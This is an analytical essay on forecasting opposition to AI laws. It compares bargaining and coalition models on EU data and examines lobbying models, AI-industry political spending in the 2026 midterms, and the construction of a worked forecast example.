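Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, focused on the first row and argued that the model seemed to add nothing if the experts who provided its inputs were also right 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had ignored the second row, where the model did twice as well. He also pointed out that Feder found the model was right when it disagreed with the experts.

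If the model beat the experts whenever they disagreed, yet both had the same success rate, then both must have missed the target in the same cases. The model's advantage was therefore in precision. Precision is useful because a legislator may already know that some AI bill will pass and want to know how strict it will be. But the 90% success rate is no evidence for the model, because the CIA could have got the same rate by asking its experts.

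According to the bibliography of *The European Union Decides* (2006), Feder first published the comparison in 1987 in an article classified as secret, so it can only cover forecasts from that year or earlier.

Green favours a different method, in which people act out the roles of the parties to a conflict. *Role Play Works* reports that students who did this for five real conflicts made correct forecasts 61% of the time, compared with 28% for game theory experts and 27% for students using unaided judgement. The game theorists did poorly, but the study didn't test Bueno de Mesquita's model specifically.

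### Tetlock's objections

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose own research found that experts are poor forecasters, raised two further objections. The first is that a hit rate means little unless the questions were hard and the forecaster raised few false alarms. A forecaster can usually be right by always predicting no rain in Phoenix, or catch every war by always predicting one. The second is that beating individual experts is easy, because a simple average of their forecasts often beats them too.

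Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, answers the first objection by listing questions that the CIA used the model to answer. They include who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, when Brazil would hold its presidential election and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These outcomes don't look easy to predict. But the CIA has declassified the questions and not when it asked them, which makes their difficulty hard to judge. The failure of the Soviet coup, for example, was much easier to predict on its last day than on its first.

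He also tested his newer model on changes in countries' levels of democracy. Using only data from 1980, the model predicted whether each of 98 countries' levels would change by 2008, and it was correct for 90 of them. Predicting change in every country would have been correct for 72.

The bargaining part of the model may have contributed little to this result. Bueno de Mesquita gave countries with the highest democracy score no flexibility, because his theory implies that their leaders have no reason to change the system. His appendix lists 22 such countries, and the model predicted no change in 22 countries. He doesn't say which countries the model predicted would stay the same, but if they were the same 22, predicting no change only in full democracies would have produced the same 90 correct answers without modeling any bargaining.

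Tetlock's second objection, about averages, matters more for choosing a model. Testing it requires a set of disputes where a simple average and the complex models can use the same inputs.

### The data on EU decisions

Political scientists who study the European Union have built such a dataset. They interviewed people with close knowledge of each law, many of whom had taken part in the negotiations for the European Commission, a national government or the European Parliament. Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, describes what the interviewers asked them to do:

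1. Pick out the most disputed issues in the proposal.
2. Define the two ends of a scale for each issue, at 0 and 100.
3. Place each government, the Commission and the Parliament on the scale.
4. Place the existing policy, where there was one, and the final outcome on the same scale.

The data also include estimates of salience. The first version covers 162 issues, and an expanded version covers 125 legislative proposals, many of which contain several issues.

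The researchers based their estimates of each government's capability on voting rules rather than interviews. When a decision had to be unanimous, they gave every government equal power. Otherwise they used an index of how often each government's vote would turn a losing coalition into a winning one.

The scales are fairly crude. Three-quarters of the 162 outcomes are multiples of ten, which Bueno de Mesquita considers too neat to be accurate. Many issues are really yes-or-no questions, with every position at either 0 or 100. If the side at 100 wins, a weighted mean of 70 correctly predicts the winner but still counts as an error of 30 points.

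### The weighted mean against the complex models

Bueno de Mesquita's challenge model did well in an early comparison of models on EU data in 1994. *The European Union Decides*, edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König, reported a larger comparison on the 162 issues. It included models of bargaining, vote trading and the EU's formal procedures. The alternatives were more accurate than the challenge model, which was much less accurate than Feder had found it to be at the CIA.

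Achen found that the weighted mean of the governments' initial positions did at least as well as any of the models. A forecaster could therefore have matched the best model by calculating this mean in a few minutes, without a theory of who would threaten whom.

The interviews are still needed despite that result, because the weighted mean uses the same expert estimates as the complex models. The experts' knowledge may account for most of the accuracy of all these methods.

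### The 2011 tests

Bueno de Mesquita designed his newer model partly to improve on this. He had experts' resolve scores for only nine EU issues, which were separate from the 162, so he tested the model on the larger sets without those scores. From the 162, he chose two groups of issues where he expected less cooperation and therefore a better fit with his theory. One contains 37 issues with no established EU position to fall back on, and the other contains 111 that were new rather than amendments to existing law.

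Each cell below gives the median error followed by the mean error, in points on the 0-to-100 scale, when every government has equal power. Half of a model's forecasts were off by less than the median error.

| Issues | Newer model | Challenge model | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with resolve scores | 7.7 / 8.9 | 18.5 / 21.5 | 12.5 / 11.8 | 20.0 / 29.4 |
| 37 with no fallback | 8.2 / 16.9 | 10.0 / 29.4 | 8.6 / 19.4 | 5.0 / 19.8 |
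| 111 new issues | 12.9 / 23.4 | 20.0 / 31.1 | 14.5 / 23.8 | 20.0 / 27.9 |
| All 162 | 12.7 / 22.8 | 20.5 / 30.2 | 14.4 / 22.5 | 20.0 / 28.2 |

The newer model clearly improves on the challenge model. Its lead over the weighted mean is harder to establish. On the nine issues its mean error is lower by 2.9 points, but errors varied a lot from issue to issue, with standard deviations of 8.1 for the newer model and 9.8 for the weighted mean. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

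√((8.1² + 9.8²) / 9) = 4.2 points.

The two methods probably tended to miss on the same issues, which would make the comparison more precise. But even if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, and a gap of 2.9 would still be within the range that chance often produces. Nine issues are too few to show that the model is better.

The model's accuracy on the nine issues depended heavily on the experts' resolve scores. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced those scores with 50 for everyone, the mean error rose from 8.9 to about 22, nearly twice the weighted mean's error. The median error rose to 16.0 with equal power and to 10.1 with power based on voting rules. *Judging Judgment* reports only the 10.1 figure for this test, although its figures for the sets of 37 and 162 issues assume equal power, which gives the newer model better results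 on those sets.

The version without resolve scores is the relevant one for AI laws, because nobody has a tested way to measure Meta's or OpenAI's resolve. A forecaster who guesses at it could do worse than one who skips the model and takes an average.

On each of the larger sets, the newer model's median error is a little smaller than the weighted mean's. Its mean error is lower on the 37 issues, about the same on the 111 and slightly higher on all 162. These results aren't independent, because 29 of the 37 issues are also among the 111, and both groups are part of the 162. The two methods made identical predictions on 63 of the 162 issues.

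Bueno de Mesquita then used a statistical procedure to find which model best explained the outcomes. This was the newer model for the nine issues and for the two less cooperative groups, and the weighted mean for the full set. He takes this as evidence that strategic models are worth the effort when the parties are really in conflict. That is plausible, and he chose the groups for reasons that don't depend on the results. However, he ran this comparison only assuming equal power, partly because those predictions fitted the known outcomes better. He also built the model himself. A test by someone else, on decisions still to be made, would be much more convincing.

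A version of the Nash bargaining solution that takes salience into account may already do better. Gerald Schneider and colleagues reported that its mean error on the 162 issues was 19.5. They didn't report median errors, so it isn't clear whether the model was usually closer or just made fewer huge mistakes.

The difference between median and mean errors matters for anyone who uses these forecasts. On the 37 issues, the weighted median has the smallest median error in the table, 5.0, but a mean error of nearly 20. It always picks a position that some government holds, so it is often exactly right and sometimes wrong by the whole length of the scale. A company planning its budget might accept occasional large errors, but a legislator with one chance to pass a bill might prefer a method that rarely makes them, even if it is rarely exactly right.

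### Errors in the experts' estimates

Slapin shows that the weighted mean's success doesn't establish that EU governments simply compromise or that formal rules hardly matter. Experts can't place a government on a scale without error, and the same error lowers some models' accuracy more than others'.

In the earlier example of a governor's veto, the procedural model predicted a bill of about 50 from the governor's ideal point of 25. If an expert mistakenly placed the governor at 33, the model would predict 66, which is 16 points too high. The same error would move a simple average of the governor's and legislature's positions by only 4 points.

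Slapin tested how much errors in the data matter by simulating 150 issues on which two players bargained exactly as a procedural model assumes. He added random errors to the positions and outcomes, then checked whether regression results would support the procedural model or the Nash bargaining solution, which behaves much like an average. He repeated this 1,000 times for each size of error.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Runs in which the true model came out ahead |
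|---|---|
| 2 points | all |
| 4 points | 77% |
| 8 points | under 2% |

Slapin thinks the error in the real data is likely to be at least about 8 points, though the dataset includes no estimate of its accuracy. If he is right, testing the models against each other on the EU data can't show whether governments follow the procedural models, because the wrong model would appear most accurate even if they did.

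This is a bigger problem for political scientists who want to know how the EU works than for forecasters, who have to use the same imprecise estimates. If averaging cancels out experts' mistakes, the weighted mean can forecast better even when it describes the bargaining wrongly. A procedural model is the better choice when the crucial positions are known precisely, for example when a governor has said publicly which clauses would lead to a veto.

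Measurement error also distorts estimates of who has influence. In a second simulation, Slapin gave the Parliament and the Council of national governments equal power. The Council's position was the average of seven estimates, while the Parliament's was a single estimate. The regression estimated the Council to be more powerful in 92% of runs. When he corrected for measurement error in the real data, the estimated influence of the Parliament and the Commission roughly doubled. The same bias could make a single AI developer look weaker than a trade association whose position is the average of its members' positions.

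### When failing to agree is very costly

Procedural models can also fail because they get the fallback outcome wrong. One example is the EU's reforms of its rules on national budgets between 1997 and 2013. Failure to agree would probably have kept some countries out of the euro in 1997, and might have helped to break up the eurozone during the later debt crisis.

Researchers compared seven models on 35 disputed issues from these reforms. They placed the fallback outcome at 0 on each issue and tried two versions of a procedural model. In both, the Commission chooses the outcome it likes best among those that can pass. In the first, governments reject anything they like less than the fallback on that issue. In the second, they fear failure so much that the fallback no longer limits what they will accept.

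The first version of the procedural model had a mean error of 31.4 points, and the second had 20.0. The weighted mean was slightly better, at 18.5. But the second version was closer to the outcome on 18 issues, compared with 11 for the weighted mean, and the two tied on six. The weighted mean had the lower average error because it tended to be closer by large margins, while the procedural model's advantages were usually small. The procedural model was also fragile, falling from second place to third from last when the researchers added random errors to the positions.

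The improvement probably came from treating the law as a package. A government that disliked one clause couldn't keep the old rule on that clause without putting the whole reform at risk. A US federal AI law could work similarly if its supporters tied audits to the preemption of state laws, because a developer that would reject audits alone might accept them to get preemption. The high-cost version would be a bad choice for a bill like SB 1047, whose opponents were content to see it fail.

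### What the tests leave out

In all the EU tests, the models received the players' positions and predicted the outcome. Someone forecasting resistance to an AI law has to predict the positions first, and the tests don't measure how well anyone can do that. Unlike EU governments, which vote on the laws they negotiate, AI companies have to influence the people who vote. None of the tests described here involved AI legislation.

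The size of the errors is also a reason for caution. On the rough stringency scale used earlier, SB 53 is only 15 points from Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits. The newer model's mean error on the full EU dataset was 22.8 points. The scales aren't strictly comparable, because EU experts defined a new one for each issue, but an error that large would be enough to confuse a law that requires audits with one that doesn't.

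Mistakes about companies' positions would add further error. The earlier table for SB 315 placed OpenAI at 40 because it had endorsed the bill. In April 2026, when OpenAI was still backing the rival bill with the liability shield, a forecaster might reasonably have placed it at 25, alongside TechNet. If the other numbers stay the same, that change lowers the weighted mean only from 33 to 31, but it lowers the weighted median from 40 to 30. That one wrong guess would have led the forecaster to predict a weaker law than the one Illinois passed.

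## Models of coalitions and lobbying money

Bargaining models start from each stakeholder's own position. Coalition models also predict which stakeholders will act together and which amendment would split them.

Suppose a bill contains a liability clause and an audit requirement. Developer X (weight 30) opposes it because of the liability clause, developer Y (weight 25) opposes it because of the audits, and a trade association (weight 15) objects to both, so the opposition has a total weight of 70. An advocacy group (weight 35) that cares only about liability and a third developer (weight 20) support the bill.

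The sponsor does better by dropping the audits than by dropping the liability clause, even though X, which has the most weight, looks like the opponent to win over on a list of positions. If the sponsor drops the audits, only Y loses interest, and the supporters outweigh the opponents by 55 to 45. If the sponsor drops the liability clause instead, X and the advocacy group both lose interest, which leaves 40 against the bill and 20 for it.

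### Coalitions of votes and of motives

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that winners want to share their gains with as few others as possible. They therefore favor minimum winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left.

| Bloc | Votes | Ideal point |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25 | 10 |
| Moderate | 40 | 40 |
| Strict | 35 | 50 |

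Any two blocs form a minimum winning coalition. Riker's argument favours the smallest, which joins the lenient and strict blocs and has 60 votes. If they settled on their weighted mean, the law would be at 33. But an alliance between these two blocs would be surprising, because they disagree more than any other pair.

Riker's argument that coalitions grow only as large as they need to be to win assumes a fixed prize that the winners take from the losers. A safety law is different, because a legislator who wants it loses nothing when others vote for it too. SB 315 needed 60 votes to pass the Illinois House and got 110. Riker's argument is more useful for predicting concessions, since a sponsor who already has enough support has little reason to weaken a bill further. The sponsor may also need the governor's support, however. California's SB 1047 passed both houses but failed because Governor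 Newsom vetoed it.

The model of EU lawmaking in *Does Implicit Voting Matter?* (Garcia Perez de Leon, 2011) fits policy disputes better. It assumes that negotiators keep track of how a vote would go even when they never hold one. A coalition's position is the mean of its members' positions, weighted by each member's voting power and how much the issue matters to it. Each member wants to be close to that position and wants its partners to be close too, because distant partners demand concessions. The model predicts that the most compact coalition wins, meaning the one whose members are on average closest to its position.

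If every bloc in the example cares equally about the bill, the moderate and strict blocs would settle at about 45, an average of 5 points from their ideal points. The average distance would be 15 points for the lenient and moderate blocs and 20 for the lenient and strict blocs. The moderate and strict blocs therefore form the most compact coalition and pass a law at 45, while a weighted mean of all three blocs would be 36. The weighted mean is lower because it gives the lenient bloc influence even when the others can outvote it.

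Garcia Perez de Leon reports that the model predicted well on 111 issues from 44 EU proposals. Companies don't vote on AI bills, so the model is at most a rough guide to which of them might sign a joint letter.

Allies can also want the same law for different reasons. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances as "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could give the Baptists' reasons in public while the bootleggers profited. But a campaign to arrest bootleggers would have split the alliance.

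In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, cast AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives who wanted protection from competitors as the bootleggers. There is little evidence that developers have supported safety laws to hurt their rivals, but supporters of the same law do have different motives. In Illinois, safety advocates wanted audits for their own sake, while OpenAI seems to have wanted similar laws in every state. An amendment requiring audits every four months, as in the Massachusetts proposal, would probably have kept the advocates' support and lost OpenAI's.

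### Grossman and Helpman's model

The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman put a price on this kind of influence in *Protection for Sale* (1994), a model of tariffs. Each interest group tells the government how much money it will give for each possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that maximises

contributions + a × public benefit.

The number a is the amount of contributions the government would give up for one more unit of public benefit. If each group matches its offers to what each policy is worth to it, the government chooses the policy that maximizes the sum of the groups' payoffs plus a times the public benefit.

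Suppose that two firms face three possible policies.

| | No rule | Light rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's payoff | 0 | −5 | −60 |
| Firm B's payoff | 0 | +10 | −20 |
| Public benefit | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Total if a = 1 | 0 | 45 | 10 |
| Total if a = 2 | 0 | 85 | 100 |

The light rule wins when a is 1 and the strict rule wins when a is 2. They tie when

5 + 40a = −80 + 90a,

which gives a = 1.7. Compared with the light rule, the strict rule provides 50 more units of public benefit, and the firms together would pay up to 85 to avoid it. The tie is at 85 / 50.

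In the same example, a legislator could split the firms' alliance by offering the light rule as a compromise. Both firms oppose the strict rule, but firm B gains from the light rule while firm A loses from it, so B would support the compromise.

The forecast depends on payoffs under rules that nobody has enacted. Suppose firm A would lose 100 under the strict rule instead of 60. The value of a at which the two rules tie then rises from 1.7 to 2.5, so the light rule wins when a is 2. Nobody could check A's figure against experience, and A has a strong incentive to exaggerate it.

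The definition of public benefit matters just as much. The example excludes the firms' profits from it, whereas Grossman and Helpman counted companies' incomes as part of public welfare. If the firms' payoffs were added to the public benefit, the light rule would total 5 + 45a and the strict rule −80 + 10a, so the light rule would score higher however much weight (a) the government gave to the public benefit.

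Trade economists can estimate an industry's payoff from a tariff using output figures that governments publish, rather than guessing. If a tariff raises the price of steel by $1 a tonne, a steelmaker gains about $1 for every tonne it produces. The model predicts more protection for an organised industry when its output is large compared with imports and when imports respond little to price.

In 1999 Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested this prediction on US industries. They measured each industry's protection in 1983 by barriers such as quotas rather than by tariffs, which international negotiations had largely fixed. They treated an industry as organised if its political donations passed a threshold. The pattern of protection broadly matched the model, but they estimated that the government gave about 98% of the weight to public welfare and 2% to contributions, which implies that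 a was around 50.

If a were 50 in the example, the government would value the strict rule's extra public benefit at 2,500, and the firms would pay at most 85 to stop the rule. An estimate from 1980s trade policy may be of little use for AI. The larger difficulty is that no published figure indicates how much firms stand to gain or lose from an audit or a liability clause, as output does for a tariff.

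### Exemptions and free riding

A legislator can also weaken the opposition by exempting some of its members. Suppose the strict rule applies only to companies above a certain size, and firm B is smaller than that. B's payoff under the strict rule rises from −20 to +10, the same as under the light rule, so B no longer has a reason to oppose the strict rule. The public benefit falls from 90 to 80 because the rule now covers fewer companies.

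The exemption lowers the tie from a = 1.7 to 55 / 40, or a = 1.375. If a is 1.5, this changes the forecast from the light rule to the strict one. But if exempting B also cut the public benefit to 70, the tie would rise to about 1.83, making the strict rule harder to pass than without the exemption.

Free riding can also remove B's money. Without the exemption, and with a still at 1.5, the firms have to pay the government 75 to stop the strict rule. A would pay up to 55 and B up to 30, so they can stop it together, but A can't if B contributes nothing. The model doesn't determine how the firms would divide the payment, so it can't predict whether B would free ride.

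A company that is exempt from a rule should stop objecting to it, while a free rider keeps objecting but spends very little on lobbying. A trade association can solve free riding by collecting dues, but it can't easily make an exempt company care about the rule.

AI laws set thresholds by both company size and computing power. SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with over $500m in annual revenue. These thresholds probably kept many small companies out of the dispute, although it is hard to prove why a company stayed silent.

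The exemption in SB 1047 worked less well, since the venture capital association still opposed the bill. An investor may expect an exempt startup to outgrow the threshold or to depend on a large developer's model. An exemption can split the opposition only if investors expect it to last and the costs to larger developers don't reach exempt companies indirectly.

### Dividing a movement

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a different split, between people who want to stop AI from replacing human workers and people who want to deploy it without such restrictions. Park and Tegmark think workers who have already lost income to AI get too little help from those whose jobs are threatened next.

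The workers' movement has m equal parts and its opponents have n. The opponents' total strength is s times the movement's. The sides fight a series of battles, each between one part of the movement and one part of the opposition, until one side has lost all its ground. In the simplest version, the movement wins each battle with probability 1 / (1 + r), where r = sm / n. When r isn't 1, its chance of winning the whole conflict is

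(1 − rᵐ) / (1 − rᵐ⁺ⁿ).

When r is 1, the chance is m / (m + n).

If the opponents are twice as strong as the movement and have two parts, a united movement wins 33% of the time. Splitting the movement into two parts lowers this to 20%, and splitting it into four lowers it to 6%. But if the opponents have ten parts with half the movement's strength in total, splitting the movement in two raises its chance of winning from 95% to 99%. Park and Tegmark prove that unity is best when the opponents are strong enough.

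A united movement facing opponents twice as strong has a 33% chance of winning, whether the opponents are united or split into two parts. Its chance rises to 52% if they are split into four.

In the model, members unite only if all agree, and each must pay a cost at the start. A member gains from uniting if the increase in the chance of victory, multiplied by the value of victory, exceeds that cost. If victory is worth 100 and unity raises the chance from 20% to 33%, a member would pay at most about 13. Someone who gives little weight to future income might value victory at only 50, and so would pay at most about 7. People who wrongly think their jobs are safe would also pay too little.

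The model assumes that the parts are equal, share a common interest and fight in a fixed order, but real allies differ in size, and one large donor can outspend all the others. The model also treats division only as a loss of strength, although a movement might deliberately use one group to persuade Democrats and another to persuade Republicans, as both sides of the AI campaigns of 2026 did. The historical examples that Park and Tegmark offer as preliminary support include the Napoleonic Wars, which are very different from contests over AI legislation.

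### Three networks in the 2026 elections

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180m to super PACs and other political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Three networks mattered most for AI regulation.

Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman backed the super PAC Leading the Future, whose leaders said they supported candidates who wanted a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025). Meta's committees focus on state politics. When Meta announced one of them, a vice president complained of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" (Quartz, *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level*). Public First Action, a nonprofit that Anthropic funds, opposes federal preemption and supports candidates who want more government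 oversight.

The donation figures in the table come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) and, for Meta, The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Network | Main donors | Spending | Candidates for Congress |
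|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50m; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m | at least $54m | 41 of 48 won, with two races uncalled |
| Meta's four committees | Meta, $65m, less $25m in refunds | not known | not applicable (state races) |
| Public First | Anthropic, at least $40m | over $63m, by its own count | 10 of 17 won |

These totals are uncertain. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future said its network, including nonprofits, raised $125m in the second half of 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the main committee's filing showed $50.3m. Some of the rest may have gone to affiliates that don't have to name their donors, and announced totals can include pledges.

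Transfers create another risk of double counting. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future sent $10m each to Think Big and American Mission, its Democratic and Republican arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding these transfers to the two arms' spending would count the same money twice.

Meta's case shows why a donation is a poor measure of effort. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) reports that Meta gave $45m to the American Technology Excellence Project in September 2025, and that the committee had spent only about $329,000 by the end of the year. The committee returned $22m the following summer, and Meta's California committee returned $3m. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments". A forecaster who used the original $65m, rather than the $40m left after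 refunds, would have overstated Meta's effort by more than 60%.

Meta also tried to influence different decisions from the other networks. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reports that its first targets were Republican candidates in Texas and at least four legislative races in Illinois. The unanimous House vote for SB 315 that spring isn't a test of whether this spending works, because the winners of the 2026 elections wouldn't take office until January 2027.

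### The contest over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district. Leading the Future's network spent about $8m against him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups that favour AI safety rules spent about $19m to support him. NDTV Profit puts Public First's share at $15m. Bores narrowly lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

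The side that spent more than twice as much lost. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10m to support him, so the result doesn't show that the attacks were more effective.

The spending also had little effect on policy relative to its size. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and told the companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". In Grossman and Helpman's terms, the amount a group should pay depends on the difference between the two policies. If the candidates would vote the same way on AI, winning this seat was worth almost nothing to either network.

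Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future was warning legislators of the consequences of writing AI laws without the industry, and Public First was promising to support those who wrote them anyway. These offers of money depend on policy, much like those in Grossman and Helpman's model, but they are addressed to every legislator who might write a bill.

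Suppose an $8m campaign makes each of 50 legislators one percentage point less likely to pass a law that would cost the industry $100m. The industry saves an expected 50 × 0.01 × $100m = $50m. But if the campaign offends voters and makes each legislator half a percentage point more likely to pass the law, the industry loses an expected $25m on top of the $8m it spent.

It isn't clear whether Bores's defeat in the primary deterred legislators or mobilised AI safety advocates. NDTV Profit reports that it mobilised advocates. Any deterrent effect would be much harder to see, because nobody can count the bills legislators decided not to write.

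### What the November results can test

Leading the Future's candidates won about 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. These rates mostly reflect which candidates the networks chose. Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. The two largest AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS cites. To measure the effect of the money, a researcher would need to know each candidate's chance of winning before the spending began.

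South Carolina was one exception. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8m there to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points. Democrats did well across the country, so her defeat alone isn't good evidence about the effect of AI money.

Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel to Congress, though both might have won without its help. Wiener wrote state AI laws in California and Rutinel did so in Colorado. They will bring that experience to Congress, and Rutinel made his central to his campaign.

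The winners' statements test Grossman and Helpman's model better than the win rates do. The model assumes the government receives the money only if it chooses the agreed policy, but in an election the donor pays first and the winner decides later. Leading the Future spent over $2m on ads supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. A donor can refuse to help next time, but that is a weaker incentive than a payment that depends on the policy chosen.

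Voters' views may also have changed what politicians were willing to do for money. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective, argued that members of Congress would fear those voters more than pro-AI spending. If he is right, *a* has risen, and the same contributions will buy less influence. A forecaster who estimated *a* from earlier elections would overestimate the industry's influence.

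But the industry can benefit without electing a majority. A federal bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so helping a modest number of sceptical senators could be enough to stop or weaken a bill. Grossman and Helpman's model has a single government, so it leaves out this advantage for opponents.

### Who speaks for a company

OpenAI says it has never donated to a super PAC, although the headline of Rogelberg's article describes a war between Anthropic and OpenAI. The $25m in question came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna in 2025. Gizmodo reported that they gave another $25m to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

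OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) that the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future was personal. The company added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* gives reasons to doubt that OpenAI was fully separate from the super PAC. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had advised on setting it up. Nathan Leamer, who runs its nonprofit affiliate Build American AI, wrote in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project and that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future denied ever receiving money from OpenAI, and the company said Lehane was no longer involved. Leamer may have been using the company's name to mean Brockman.

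The policy positions of OpenAI and its investor Andreessen Horowitz overlapped only partly. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, while a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Build American AI endorsed the bill after it had passed, and Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its co-author. A forecaster who treated OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as a single stakeholder would have missed their disagreement over SB 315.

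OpenAI's president and some of its staff also funded opposing sides. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that aims to counter Leading the Future. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that. The Brockmans had given more than a hundred times the employees' total.

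The employees also had influence because they could leave. Emarat Al Youm (2026), citing Semafor, describes leaked messages in which they warned that Brockman's donations might drive staff to Anthropic. By September the Brockmans had backed out of giving Leading the Future a further $25m. Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. This supports the earlier prediction that developers worry about their reputation with researchers, although public criticism could also have changed his mind.

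AI company employees have also signed a letter asking for tools to pace development. Signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than giving $200,000, so it is weaker evidence of how strongly each person feels. The letter can give a better idea of how many employees agree, which can't be judged from seven donors.

Trade associations raise the opposite problem, since one organisation speaks for many companies. Suppose a bill would cost three of an association's ten members $20m each and bring the other seven $2m each. Together, the members would lose $46m, so the association may well oppose the bill even though most of them would gain. The seven have little reason to start an argument over $2m, especially if they need the association's help on taxes or trade. If each member had an equal vote and used it, the association would support the bill.

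Some members of TechNet and CCIA may therefore not share their association's objections. Minutes or records of internal votes would show which members agree, but associations rarely publish them.

### Choosing the unit to model

A forecaster should model whoever decides on the response. The company or association that files a registered position decides it. Brockman decided whether to make his second $25m payment, and his employees mattered because they could put pressure on him. A model that treated OpenAI as a single stakeholder that wanted national rules could not have predicted that he would cancel the payment.

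To predict the content of a law, the forecaster has to combine these units into coalitions without counting anyone's influence twice. In the earlier table for SB 315, OpenAI supported the bill with a capability of 40. Adding Leading the Future's money to that figure would have counted the super PAC as a supporter of audits before it or its affiliates had endorsed them, so the super PAC needs its own row. If the Brockmans' donations count towards its capability, they shouldn't also count towards OpenAI's.

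Modeling a company's executives, investors and staff separately requires more estimates, so it is worth doing only when they control separate resources or are likely to act differently. Meta paid for its committees itself, so the company is probably the right unit. For OpenAI in 2026, a forecaster needed to model at least three actors: the company, Brockman and the employees who opposed his donations.

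## Making and scoring a forecast

After choosing which stakeholders to model, a forecaster has to turn incomplete records into probabilities, then check whether those probabilities were more accurate than a quick guess. The example below uses an invented state bill that requires large AI developers to hire an independent safety auditor every year, along with five invented stakeholders. Three are frontier developers named Alder, Birch and Cedar. The fourth is a trade association that lobbies for all three, and the fifth is the bill's author, a senator who works closely with safety groups.

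### Step 1: write questions that can be settled

"Will Alder resist the bill?" has no agreed answer, because Alder could praise the bill in public while its trade association tries to kill it. These questions do have answers:

- Will the staff analysis for the first committee hearing list Alder under "oppose" or "oppose unless amended"?
- Will the same analysis list Alder under "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended"?
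- Will the version that the committee approves still require an audit every year?

The forecaster should also write down how to treat awkward cases. Here, a trade association's letter counts as Alder's position only if Alder signs it, and the questions are void if the committee never hears the bill.

The right wording for a forecast question depends on the state's lobbying disclosure rules. Montana, Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin make lobbyists disclose their positions on bills, while New York requires only the bill numbers, according to Reinvent Albany (2026), a group that campaigns for open government. Lobbying reports could settle a question about Alder's position in Colorado, but the same question might have no official answer in New York.

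Using language models to write the questions is risky. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that in the company's trials, the models wrote questions that relied on data nobody collects. An example would be "How much will Alder spend on lobbying against this bill?", because federal filings and those of many states don't break down spending by bill.

### Step 2: find a base rate

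Suppose that Alder opposed three of the last four comparable bills. If it opposes a fraction p of such bills in the long run, the probability of exactly three in four is 4p³(1 − p). A uniform prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before looking at the record. Combining the two, and scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a density of

20p³(1 − p).

The distribution's mean is 2/3, or about 0.67, which is the probability that Alder opposes the next bill. A quicker way to get this number is to add one to the number of bills Alder opposed, add two to the total number of bills, and divide: (3 + 1) / (4 + 2).

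The probability that p, Alder's long-run rate, is below x is 5x⁴ − 4x⁵. This equals 5% when x is about 0.34 and 95% when x is about 0.92, so the 90% range for p is 0.34 to 0.92. Four bills are too few to tell whether Alder opposes most audit bills or fewer than half.

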